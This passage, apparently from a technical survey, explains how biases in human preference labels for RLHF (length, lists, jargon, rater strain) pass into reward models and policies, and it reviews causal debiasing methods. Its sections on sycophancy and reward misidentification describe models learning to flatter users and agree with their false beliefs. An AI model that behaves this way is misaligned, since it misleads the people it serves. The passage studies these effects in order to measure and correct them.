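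In this model, correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to detect because it raises the standard error of a vote share near 50% from about 1.6 points to about 7. It does not create or enlarge the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all these values as illustrations, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

Strain is a confounder in the strict sense only if it is linked to the prompts a rater sees. That could happen if managers schedule distressing prompts in long blocks, because the block determines both the current prompt and the rater's state. Shuffling the prompts would break the link within a session, but strain would still shift the average label if the work as a whole is stressful.

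The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires company records and a way to separate the effect of exposure from that of changes in the tasks. Outsiders could test other predictions by checking whether public models are especially validating on prompts about distress or loneliness but not on other prompts. As the researchers acknowledge, such a pattern would be weak evidence because a company may have trained for it deliberately. They would count it against the hypothesis if labels stayed stable after adjusting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

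### Collecting labels differently

Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the arrow from the rater's expertise to the prompt. In the rare-disease example, it would replace the misleading 75% with the 40% that holds for all users. Randomly assigning objectives as well would produce the mismatched cases that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models lacked, since some raters would judge the helpfulness of replies to dangerous requests.

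A drawback of random assignment is that many raters who receive a question about a rare disease can't tell whether the answer is true. They also have to guess what the person who asked it wanted. The result is an average over the rater pool, whose members may differ from the eventual users, and the Borda count still determines how the raters' disagreements combine.

Recording who gave each label, and when, lets developers separate some of these causes. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes having users compare responses from two different models, then inferring how attentive each user is from their choices over time. This method draws on what users know about their own questions while giving less reliable users less influence. But if the stronger model also writes longer responses, someone who always picks the longer one may look attentive.

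Repeating items would help test for strain. If the same rater judges the same pair early and late in a shift, the texts and the person stay fixed while the rater's state may change. Raters are often inconsistent anyway, so a developer would need to repeat many pairs. The developer would also need to vary which pairs come first, since people may remember their earlier answers.

Another option is an **instrumental variable**, something outside the system that changes a cause and has no other way of affecting the outcome. In the earlier example of exercise and weight, it could be a gym voucher that researchers post to people chosen at random. If the voucher adds one hour of exercise a week and lowers weight by half a kilogram on average, each hour lowers weight by half a kilogram, even if nobody measured income. The calculation rests on three conditions:

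- **Relevance:** the voucher really changes how much people exercise.
- **Independence:** nothing that affects weight also affects who gets a voucher.
- **Exclusion:** the voucher affects weight only through exercise.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* proposes randomly assigned response templates as an instrument for RLHF. A template would fix the format of a response independently of its content, and the effect of response quality on preference would be

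Cov(template, preference) / Cov(template, quality)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two variables vary together. Random assignment secures independence, but the proposal has trouble with the other two conditions. A template that changes only the format leaves the content's quality alone, so relevance fails and the denominator is zero. If raters like some formats more than others, the template also affects their choices without changing quality, so exclusion fails too. The paper defines preference as the user's true preference, which would avoid the second problem, but developers observe only the labels.

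Small violations can produce large errors. Suppose one unit of quality raises a response's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A list template improves quality by 0.05 units, which adds 1 point, and raters' liking for lists adds another 6. The formula divides the total of 7 points by 0.05 and gives 140 points per unit, seven times the true effect. If random templates leave the content unchanged, comparing win rates between them still directly measures how much raters reward format.

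An instrumental variable seems better suited to voluntary feedback. A chatbot could ask a random half of its users to vote. Suppose that among 1,000 users who aren't asked, 100 vote and 80 of them approve, while among 1,000 who are asked, 300 vote and 180 approve. The request brings in 200 extra voters, 100 of whom approve, so approval is 50% among people who vote only when asked and 80% among those who volunteer. This holds if the request doesn't change anyone's opinion or put off people who would otherwise have voted. Approval among users who never vote remains unknown.

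Random assignment can't remove a heuristic that all raters share, because every group of raters will have it. Repeating items doesn't help either, because raters will apply the same heuristic again.

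## How a bias in the labels grows in the reward model and the policy

Suppose raters choose the response that agrees with the user 62% of the time when two responses are equally good. Few people would notice a bias this small in the finished chatbot, but it can grow at two stages of training. The reward model may give agreement more weight than the raters did, and a policy trained on its scores may end up agreeing almost always.

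### Causal confusion

A reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still be a very poor objective to optimize. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early systematic demonstration of this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained a reward model for each of three tasks on 52,326 comparisons. They generated the labels from a known reward function, so they could check the results against it.

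| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on the learned reward | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. Ranking them by how close they came to the mouth therefore gave almost the same order as ranking them by how far they went towards the back of the head, and the reward model learned the second ranking. The robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, sometimes past it. This policy scored 277 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 124, so a better reinforcement learning algorithm would not have helped.

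**Causal confusion** means relying on something that merely accompanies the cause of a reward. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, found similar failures in a grid world, where a reward model could reward the still water in an agent's glass as if it were arrival at the goal.

### From labels to reward model

Language model responses have many more features that can be confused with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five of them: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. It tested four existing reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

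They first looked for imbalances in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response had a list structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

These figures can't show whether annotators liked the jargon itself or something that came with it, so the researchers made controlled pairs. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one with the original, because both include the other effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the reward models' scores.

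With jargon isolated in this way, people chose the version that had it only 20.9% of the time, while the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time. A plausible explanation is that jargon in the training data often came with expertise, and the reward models kept rewarding jargon even when the response showed no more expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that features stand out more when nothing else differs. The two groups of raters were also different people.

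Length showed a similar gap, with reward models choosing the longer version 60.1% of the time and people choosing it 33.7% of the time. Lists showed no such gap. The reward models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people favoured it about as often. A strong preference in a reward model is therefore not enough to show that training exaggerated it.

Averaged across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's. The change of sign seems more important, because it means that people, on average, mildly disliked the features that the models rewarded.

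The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts. The agreement measure scores a unanimous vote as 100% and a split vote as about 67%, so three raters choosing at random would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. Even a perfect reward model would often disagree with majorities like these. Agreement was higher on vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three judges for that category were the researchers.

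Sycophancy was also the feature on which reward models and other AI judges differed most clearly. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Developers who replace human raters with such judges could therefore add a bias that their raters didn't have.

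A small share of the labels can create a strong bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed the responses containing lists from a dataset of about 71,600 pairs, then added about 500 pairs (0.7% of the data) in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. The same share of pairs favouring bold type raised its preference for bold type from 57.5% to 88%.

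So few added pairs can have this effect because the two responses in each pair differ only in format, so only format can explain the label. The rest of the data also contained no pairs in which a response with a list lost. Real labels are more mixed, and 500 of them would probably have a smaller effect.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair their reward models with **counterfactual data augmentation**, which adds altered copies of existing examples. They selected training pairs in which neither response showed the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, keeping the original preference label. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. For lists and jargon, they also included some ordinary pairs.

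The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in how often the model favours it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
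| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The models had not favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did, so pushing them away from these features may have made the models worse.

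That risk arises because the feature appears only in losing responses, which teaches the reward model to penalise it. Teaching the model to ignore the feature would require pairs in which it makes no difference. Developers therefore need to measure people's preference for the feature before choosing how many pairs to add. Training on length, jargon and vagueness pairs together brought the preference for jargon to just over 23%, close to the human 20.9%, but left the preference for length at 45.2%, well above the human 33.7%. The study didn't train a policy on the repaired reward models, so it can't show whether the repair would last through policy training.

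### From reward model to policy

The policy's training objective, as in InstructGPT, is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. If training could reach the best possible policy, that policy would be

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy because the objective for any other policy falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from this one. Training thus reweights responses that the starting policy could already produce, and a small β makes the reweighting steep.

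Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to work out when training makes a policy agree more with users' false beliefs. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Write t for 1/β, the strength of optimisation, and E₀ for an average over the starting policy's responses to one prompt. The trained policy's rate of agreement is

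E₀[g · e^(tr)] / E₀[e^(tr)]

Subtracting the starting rate, E₀[g], gives

change = (E₀[g · e^(tr)] − E₀[g] · E₀[e^(tr)]) / E₀[e^(tr)] = Cov₀(g, e^(tr)) / Z

The denominator is always positive, so the covariance fixes the direction. Agreement increases exactly when agreeing responses tend to have larger values of e^(tr).

When optimisation is weak, t is small and e^(tr) is approximately 1 + tr. The constant 1 contributes nothing to a covariance, and Z is close to 1, so

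change ≈ t · Cov₀(g, r)

Now suppose a share p of the starting policy's responses agree. Let R₁ be the average reward of the agreeing responses and R₀ that of the correcting ones. Then

Cov₀(g, r) = p·R₁ − p·(p·R₁ + (1 − p)·R₀) = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

Weak optimisation makes agreement more common on a single prompt exactly when agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Over many prompts, agreement rises on average exactly when the mean of p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀) is positive, so a few prompts with large reward gaps can outweigh many with small ones.

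Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. The Bradley-Terry model learns this gap when agreeing responses win 62% of comparisons. Training multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing, initially 0.25, by e^(0.5/β).

| β | Agreement after training | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.8% | 20.8% |
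| 1 | 29.2% | 28.0% |
| 0.2 | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 100.0% |

The raters' 62% preference for agreement becomes a policy that agrees 97% of the time. This calculation assumes training reaches the ideal policy, which real training only approximates.

The same formula applies to other biases, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use it to trace their hypothetical effect of strain. If strain added 0.12 to the reward gap, as in the earlier illustration, then with β = 0.1 it would multiply the odds of the comforting response by e^1.2, or about 3.3.

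### Why a small bonus wins a large competition

Lowering β also increases the advantage of good responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and each contributes its own factor to the reweighting. Whether quality keeps pace with the bias depends on which part the policy can increase more easily.

Limiting the policy to some share p of its original responses lowers the training objective by β · ln(1/p). Suppose β = 0.1, half of the original responses contain a list, and a list adds 0.5 to the score. Always using lists then raises the average reward by 0.25, with a penalty of 0.07. If only one response in a thousand contains a real insight, always producing one carries a penalty of 0.69, and the average reward has to rise by more than that for the objective to increase. Zhang and colleagues make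 the same general point that formatting is easier to change than content.

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, shows this competition without any training. A response wins if the other N − 1 all score lower. If U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, its chance of being chosen is its original probability times N · U^(N−1), ignoring ties. Shapira and colleagues show that the resulting change in agreement is

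N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

With N = 1,000, the factor U^999 is about 0.37 for a response at the edge of the top 0.1% and 0.00004 for one at the edge of the top 1%. Only the very top of the score distribution matters, and a small bonus can dominate there.

Suppose response quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, half the responses contain a list regardless of quality, and a list adds 0.5 to the score. Lists then account for only about 6% of the variance in scores.

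| Score above | How rare such a response is | Share with a list |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Every response | 50% |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 66% |
| 2 | 1 in 22 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 in 265 | 82% |
| 4 | 1 in 7,600 | 88% |

A response needs a quality above 4 to score above 4, or above 3.5 if it contains a list. Responses with a quality above 3.5 are about seven times as common as those above 4. The winning response is still unusually good, so the bias can go unnoticed.

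Zhang and colleagues observed both effects in practice. They trained a policy with a reward model that had injected preferences for lists and bold type. Before training, the policy used lists in 27% of responses and bold type in 0.4%. In offline DPO, their simplest method, the reward model scored a single batch of the starting policy's responses, and the policy was trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. Iterative DPO repeated this with fresh responses from the updated policy.

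| Training method | Responses with lists | Responses with bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.4% |
| Offline DPO | 45% | 4% |
| PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | 47% | 23% |
| Iterative DPO | 56% | 27% |

Bold type increased far more when the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score. A format that is rare in the first batch can become common in the second, which gives the reward model many more examples to reward. Iterative DPO also raised the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 10% to 33%, so a developer watching only the win rate would have considered the training a success.

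The injected bias did not cause all of this. In a separate experiment with another starting policy, a reward model trained without the injected pairs also increased the use of both formats.

### Which rater bias produces the gap

The average reward of agreeing responses depends on the labels for **mixed pairs**, in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues use B for the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, averaged over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters exactly and data are unlimited, the reward gap for each pair equals its log-odds, so B equals R₁ − R₀.

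B can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose that 80% of agreeing responses are subtle and beat a correction 70% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.85. The other 20% grovel and win only 1% of the time, which gives log-odds of −4.60. Agreeing responses then win 56% of comparisons overall, but B is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.24.

If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit exactly, the reward gap is guaranteed to be positive only when B is large enough. Suppose all the probabilities on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average. Then

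R₁ − R₀ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, B must exceed 0.22. The researchers construct a case with B = 0.32 where the fitted model still gives agreeing responses a lower average reward.

B can be positive even if raters don't enjoy flattery, because they may share the user's misconception and choose the response they believe is true. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that labels from people who judge their own prompts produce more sycophantic policies than labels from independent raters. Consistent with this, Chatbot Arena users strongly preferred agreement when they were wrong about moral or personal matters, but nobody has tested the conjecture by training policies on both kinds of label.

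### When agreement does not grow

If the reward model scores corrections higher throughout the distribution, optimisation reduces agreement by the same mathematics. Optimisation cannot change the rate of agreement if the starting policy always agrees or never does. Shapira and colleagues add that it has almost no effect on a policy confident in its own knowledge, because p(1 − p) is close to zero. This is less true under strong optimisation. With the gap of 0.5 and β = 0.1, a policy that initially agreed in one of every thousand responses would end up agreeing 13% of the time.

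The effect on agreement can also reverse as optimisation gets stronger. In the example with grovelling responses, the average reward favours correction, and weak optimisation (β = 20) lowers agreement from 20% to 19.9%. Stronger optimisation (β = 1) raises it to 32%, because the policy drops the grovelling and keeps the subtle flattery that raters liked.

Rare, excellent corrections have the opposite effect. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 5. Agreement rises from 20% to 22% at β = 5 but falls to 8% at β = 1, because the policy then puts most of its probability on the few corrections that score 5.

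Best-of-N sampling depends on the highest scores in the same way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models it as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. Drawing more samples can keep helping, but it can do harm if the scores of incorrect answers are widely spread. For example, suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Incorrect answers score lower on average, but they outnumber correct ones by about 17 to 1 among scores above 4.

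Some behaviours don't drift. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, ordinary RLHF didn't change a small Llama model's expressed confidence or its accuracy on factual questions.

### Measuring the drift towards agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a false belief. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer or "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they told a language model to endorse the user's view in 64 responses and correct it in another 64. They scored all 128 with three public reward models ranging from 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

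The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The larger models were no better than the smallest.

The instructions probably changed more than whether a response agreed with the user. A response written to support the user may also sound warmer and more certain, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect a preference for that style.

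The researchers then applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The theorem did not guarantee this, because they had sorted the prompts by average score, whereas best-of-N depends on the highest scores. The result suggests that the average gap helps predict whether sycophancy will rise or fall, even when the gap is measured on another model's instructed responses. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from, but that comparison can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

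### A penalty that cancels the drift

The formula for the trained policy also shows how large a correction needs to be. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among the starting policy's agreeing responses and m₀ the average among its correcting ones. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies the odds by e^(−λ/β), so the two effects cancel when

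λ = β · ln(m₁/m₀)

If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. When every agreeing response scores 0.5 too high, λ is 0.5. In the grovelling example with β = 1, λ is 0.63, even though the agreeing responses have the lower average reward.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, this penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would produce without it. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds within each group, so the policy can still learn to write better corrections. It only prevents an increase in agreement, so the original 20% remains.

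Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a version with a single λ that holds agreement steady on average. Both versions need a detector to identify which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. Endorsement can be implicit, and a policy trained against the penalty may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The researchers didn't train a policy with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

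Penalising agreement may also change other features of a policy's responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. Discouraging agreement could therefore make responses longer, even if developers had already removed a length bias from the reward model.

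## Removing the effect of a named artifact

Most early attempts to remove an artifact from a reward model dealt with length, because a word count is enough to measure it. The same approach works for anything else a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. A penalty on agreement instead needs a detector that can recognise it. Artifacts that nobody has named in advance need other methods, such as building special training pairs.

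### Early methods for length

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) did this by making the length differences between chosen and rejected responses symmetric around zero. On one dataset, the trained policy wrote shorter and better responses than the model it started from. On another, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length.

Shen and colleagues instead trained two reward models together as a **product of experts**. The main expert had 7 billion parameters. The "bias-only" expert had 560 million, a higher learning rate, and input text with random noise added, so that it would pick up only crude patterns. Training multiplies the two experts' predictions, which amounts to adding their scores on a log scale. If a longer response wins with log-odds of 1.5 and the bias-only expert contributes 0.5 because of the response's length,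 the main expert needs to contribute only 1.0. Developers then discard the bias-only expert and use the main one to train the policy.

Training with an ordinary reward model made one policy's responses 34% longer on HH-RLHF prompts. Training with the product of experts made them 14% longer, and human judges preferred them slightly more often than not. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 with one base model, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with another.

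The method does not train the small expert to learn length specifically. At every size the researchers compared, its accuracy in predicting labels was within one percentage point of the main expert's, which a rule based on length could hardly achieve on HH-RLHF. The small expert had probably also learned something about quality, so discarding it may discard some of that knowledge.

*ODIN* (2024) measures length directly. Its reward model extracts one set of features from a text and has two outputs, a quality score q and a length score l. Their sum predicts the label, and training also minimises

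|corr(q, length)| − corr(l, length) + |w_q · w_l|

where w_q and w_l are the weights that turn the features into the two scores. This pushes the correlation between q and length towards zero and the correlation between l and length towards 1. The last term is zero when the two sets of weights point in perpendicular directions. Only q goes on to train the policy.

On a dataset of human-written conversations, the correlation between score and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Among policies whose responses had similar lengths, both GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred those trained with ODIN.

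The accuracy figures are less reassuring. Raters had chosen the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN's scores matched their choices in 82.4% of those pairs and in 45.4% of the pairs where they had chosen the shorter one, so it still scored the longer response higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

This is possible because ODIN measures correlation across responses to many different prompts, while a label compares two responses to the same prompt. Consider these scores:

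| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 1.0 |
| A | 200 words | 2.0 |
| B | 300 words | 0.5 |
| B | 400 words | 1.5 |

The correlation between length and score is zero, yet the longer response to each prompt scores one point higher. Lowering both scores for prompt B doesn't change any predicted label, because an offset that depends only on the prompt cancels out. A reward model can therefore satisfy the penalty and still score longer responses higher. ODIN's figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

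A later method shows the same gap between correlations across prompts and within prompts. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects a finished reward model by estimating how its scores vary with length and subtracting the estimate, which takes 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on a single processor. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested this method on five reward models. Across prompts in AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, four of the five models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses after the correction.

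### Counterfactual invariance

Wang and colleagues, whose causal graph makes length a cause of both the text and the label, begin with a definition of what a reward model should ignore. Let Z be the artifact, and let T(z) be the prompt and response as they would have been if Z had been z and nothing else had interfered. A reward model r is **counterfactually invariant** to Z if

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

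Suppose someone wrote 100 words about descaling a kettle. A length-invariant reward model would give that text the same score as the one this person would have written if limited to 50 words. Nobody can check this invariance directly, because the shorter text was never written.

The definition comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who worked out which traces invariance leaves in ordinary data. An invariant score can depend only on the part of the text that the artifact does not influence. If that part helps to determine the label, and the artifact is linked to the label too, the graph contains

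unaffected part of the text → label ← artifact

The label is a collider on the path between the artifact and the unaffected part, so it blocks that path. If no other path connects the two, they are independent, and any score based only on the unaffected part is also independent of the artifact.

Other ways of producing the data imply a different independence:

| How the data arose | Example | What an invariant score must satisfy |
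|---|---|---|
| The text influences the label, and a common cause may link the label to the artifact | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful. The artifact is its sentiment. | Score independent of the artifact |
| The text influences the label, and the dataset keeps cases depending on label and artifact | A site publishes every positive review, but a negative one only if readers found it helpful. | Score independent of the artifact among cases with the same label |
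| The label influences the text | A critic decides on a star rating, then writes the review. The artifact is the film's genre. | Score independent of the artifact among cases with the same label |

The middle row also requires that the artifact and the label be only spuriously connected, meaning that no part of the text carries a real effect from one to the other.

Enforcing the wrong independence condition can do harm. In one experiment by Veitch and colleagues, the label was a product's category, which influenced what people wrote in their reviews, so the right condition was independence within each label. Enforcing overall independence instead made the model's predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives.

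Raters judge text that has already been written, so the top row normally applies to human preference labels. If the graph is right, independence is necessary for a score to be invariant, but it is not sufficient, because a score that satisfies it may still change when the length of a response changes.

### The penalty

To enforce independence, Wang and colleagues use the **maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

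MMD(P, Q) = largest value over h of (average of h under P − average of h under Q)²

Here h ranges over a family of smooth functions. If h(s) = s were the only function, MMD would compare average scores. Adding h(s) = s² would also make it sensitive to differences in spread. With a rich enough family, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

For an artifact that is either present or absent, the penalty compares the scores of responses with it and without it. Length takes too many values for that, so the researchers sort responses into bins by length and compare every bin with every other. Ten bins give 45 comparisons. Training then minimises

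Bradley-Terry loss + λ · (sum of MMD over all pairs of bins)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since each bin mixes responses to different prompts, a reward model can still favour the longer of two responses that fall in the same bin.

This is the unconditional version. The conditional version separates chosen responses from rejected ones and applies the penalty within each group. Wang and colleagues justify this on the practical grounds that developers mostly care about producing responses like the chosen ones. Their causal graph doesn't support it, because splitting responses by label conditions on a collider.

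In the earlier worked example, raters add 1.0 to a response's log-odds of winning for being better and 0.5 for being longer. Suppose the longer response is better in exactly half the pairs. Among winning responses, 77% of the shorter ones are better than their competitors, compared with 68% of the longer ones, because a shorter response has to overcome the raters' preference for length. A perfect measure of quality would therefore give shorter winners higher scores on average, and the conditional penalty would wrongly discourage that difference.

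### Four experiments

Wang and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggested an answer and expressed doubt about it. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20%. After training a policy on each reward model, they sampled 50 responses to every test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase.

| Reward model | Prompts where all 50 responses contained the phrase |
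|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.67% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.64% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.78% |

The user's suggestion was always correct, so the phrase was always true. The experiment shows that the penalty can weaken a verbal habit, but not whether the policy would contradict a user who is wrong. In Ng and colleagues' version, where users sometimes guessed wrong, the method did little better than chance on its worst test set.

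Counting only prompts where all 50 responses contain the phrase also exaggerates small changes. If each response independently contained the phrase 97% of the time, all 50 would contain it for only 22% of prompts. Most of the conditional policy's responses may therefore still have contained the phrase.

The conditional version had an advantage here because the researchers inserted the phrase after they knew which response was chosen. The label therefore influenced the text, and in that case the conditional penalty is the correct one under Veitch and colleagues' theorem. Human raters read the text before they label it, so this success may not carry over to human labels.

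**Length.** The researchers trained 60 policies with the conditional MMD penalty, varying the number of bins, λ and the KL coefficient. They trained another 56 with an ordinary reward model and various length penalties. At a given response length, the policies trained with the MMD penalty generally won more comparisons with the starting model. Reward models with a larger λ also ranked shorter responses higher, but this doesn't show which λ, if any, makes a reward model neutral to length.

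**Concepts in reviews.** The reward model had to prefer the correct answer about whether a review was positive or negative. The researchers selected training data in which all the positive reviews concerned one concept, such as food. In the table, a bias score above zero means that the trained policy tends to answer "positive" when the concept appears, and zero is best. Accuracy is for reviews that contain the concept.

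| | Ordinary | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, price: accuracy | 71.47% | 99.04% | 98.35% |
| Yelp, price: bias | 18.88 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| IMDB, music: accuracy | 73.98% | 55.73% | 88.35% |
| IMDB, music: bias | 13.49 | 2.86 | 9.52 |
| Amazon shoes, colour: accuracy | 72.47% | 80.73% | 70.41% |
| Amazon shoes, colour: bias | 15.48 | 2.45 | 3.93 |

The conditional version reduced bias most in all three cases, but on the IMDB film reviews it also lowered accuracy to near chance. A policy that guesses at random has no bias towards any concept, so the low bias there partly reflects lost ability. The other two IMDB concepts showed the same pattern.

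The unconditional penalty can miss this kind of shortcut. Suppose a reward model scores "positive" as +1 and "negative" as −1 when a review mentions food, and does the reverse when it doesn't. Training includes both answers to every review, so half the scores are +1 and half are −1 whether or not the review mentions food, and the penalty is zero. The conditional penalty compares the scores of only the correct answers between reviews that mention food and reviews that don't. The reviews that don't mention food are all negative, so their correct answers all score +1. Some reviews that mention food are also negative, but their correct answers score −1, so the two distributions differ.

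**Discrimination.** The researchers selected 35,567 examples from HH-RLHF that mentioned age, gender or race, and sorted them into 60 demographic bins. They then tested the policies on decisions about people, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect of demographic attributes on these decisions fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. However, when a person's name only hinted at gender, the conditional penalty increased gender's effect from 0.181 to 0.264. GPT-4o's ratings of general response quality hardly changed.

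The unconditional penalty did better in this experiment, which used human labels, and much worse on the planted phrase. We would expect this from Veitch and colleagues' theorem, although two experiments with different measures are weak evidence.

### Adjusting for a recorded confounder

Sometimes the confounder is a recorded fact about how a label arose, and the backdoor adjustment formula then offers an alternative to penalties. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use it on two datasets. In HH-RLHF, the confounder is whether raters were judging helpfulness or harmlessness, which also affected the prompts they wrote. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and votes, it is which of 18 communities a post came from. An academic forum attracts different questions from a cooking forum, and its members upvote different answers. (Wang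 and colleagues also use the name "Causal DPO", for a method that adds their MMD penalty to DPO.)

DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It treats β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) as the score of response y. Le and colleagues insert a value u of the confounder into the prompt, which gives a score s(y, u), and minimise

−average over u of log σ(s(chosen, u) − s(rejected, u))

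The experiments use both values of u for HH-RLHF, which doubles the computation, and four randomly chosen communities out of 18 for SHP. The table shows how the results change from ordinary DPO to the paper's method. Reward accuracy is agreement with held-out labels. The win rate is how often another language model preferred the policy's response to the one that people had chosen.

| Starting model | Accuracy, SHP | Accuracy, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF |
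|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% → 64.5% | 57.4% → 58.2% | 52.7% → 54.5% | 56.5% → 56.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.6% → 63.7% | 58.2% → 60.2% | 52.8% → 55.0% | 54.7% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% → 64.5% | 60.2% → 62.9% | 55.0% → 55.5% | 58.2% → 57.5% |

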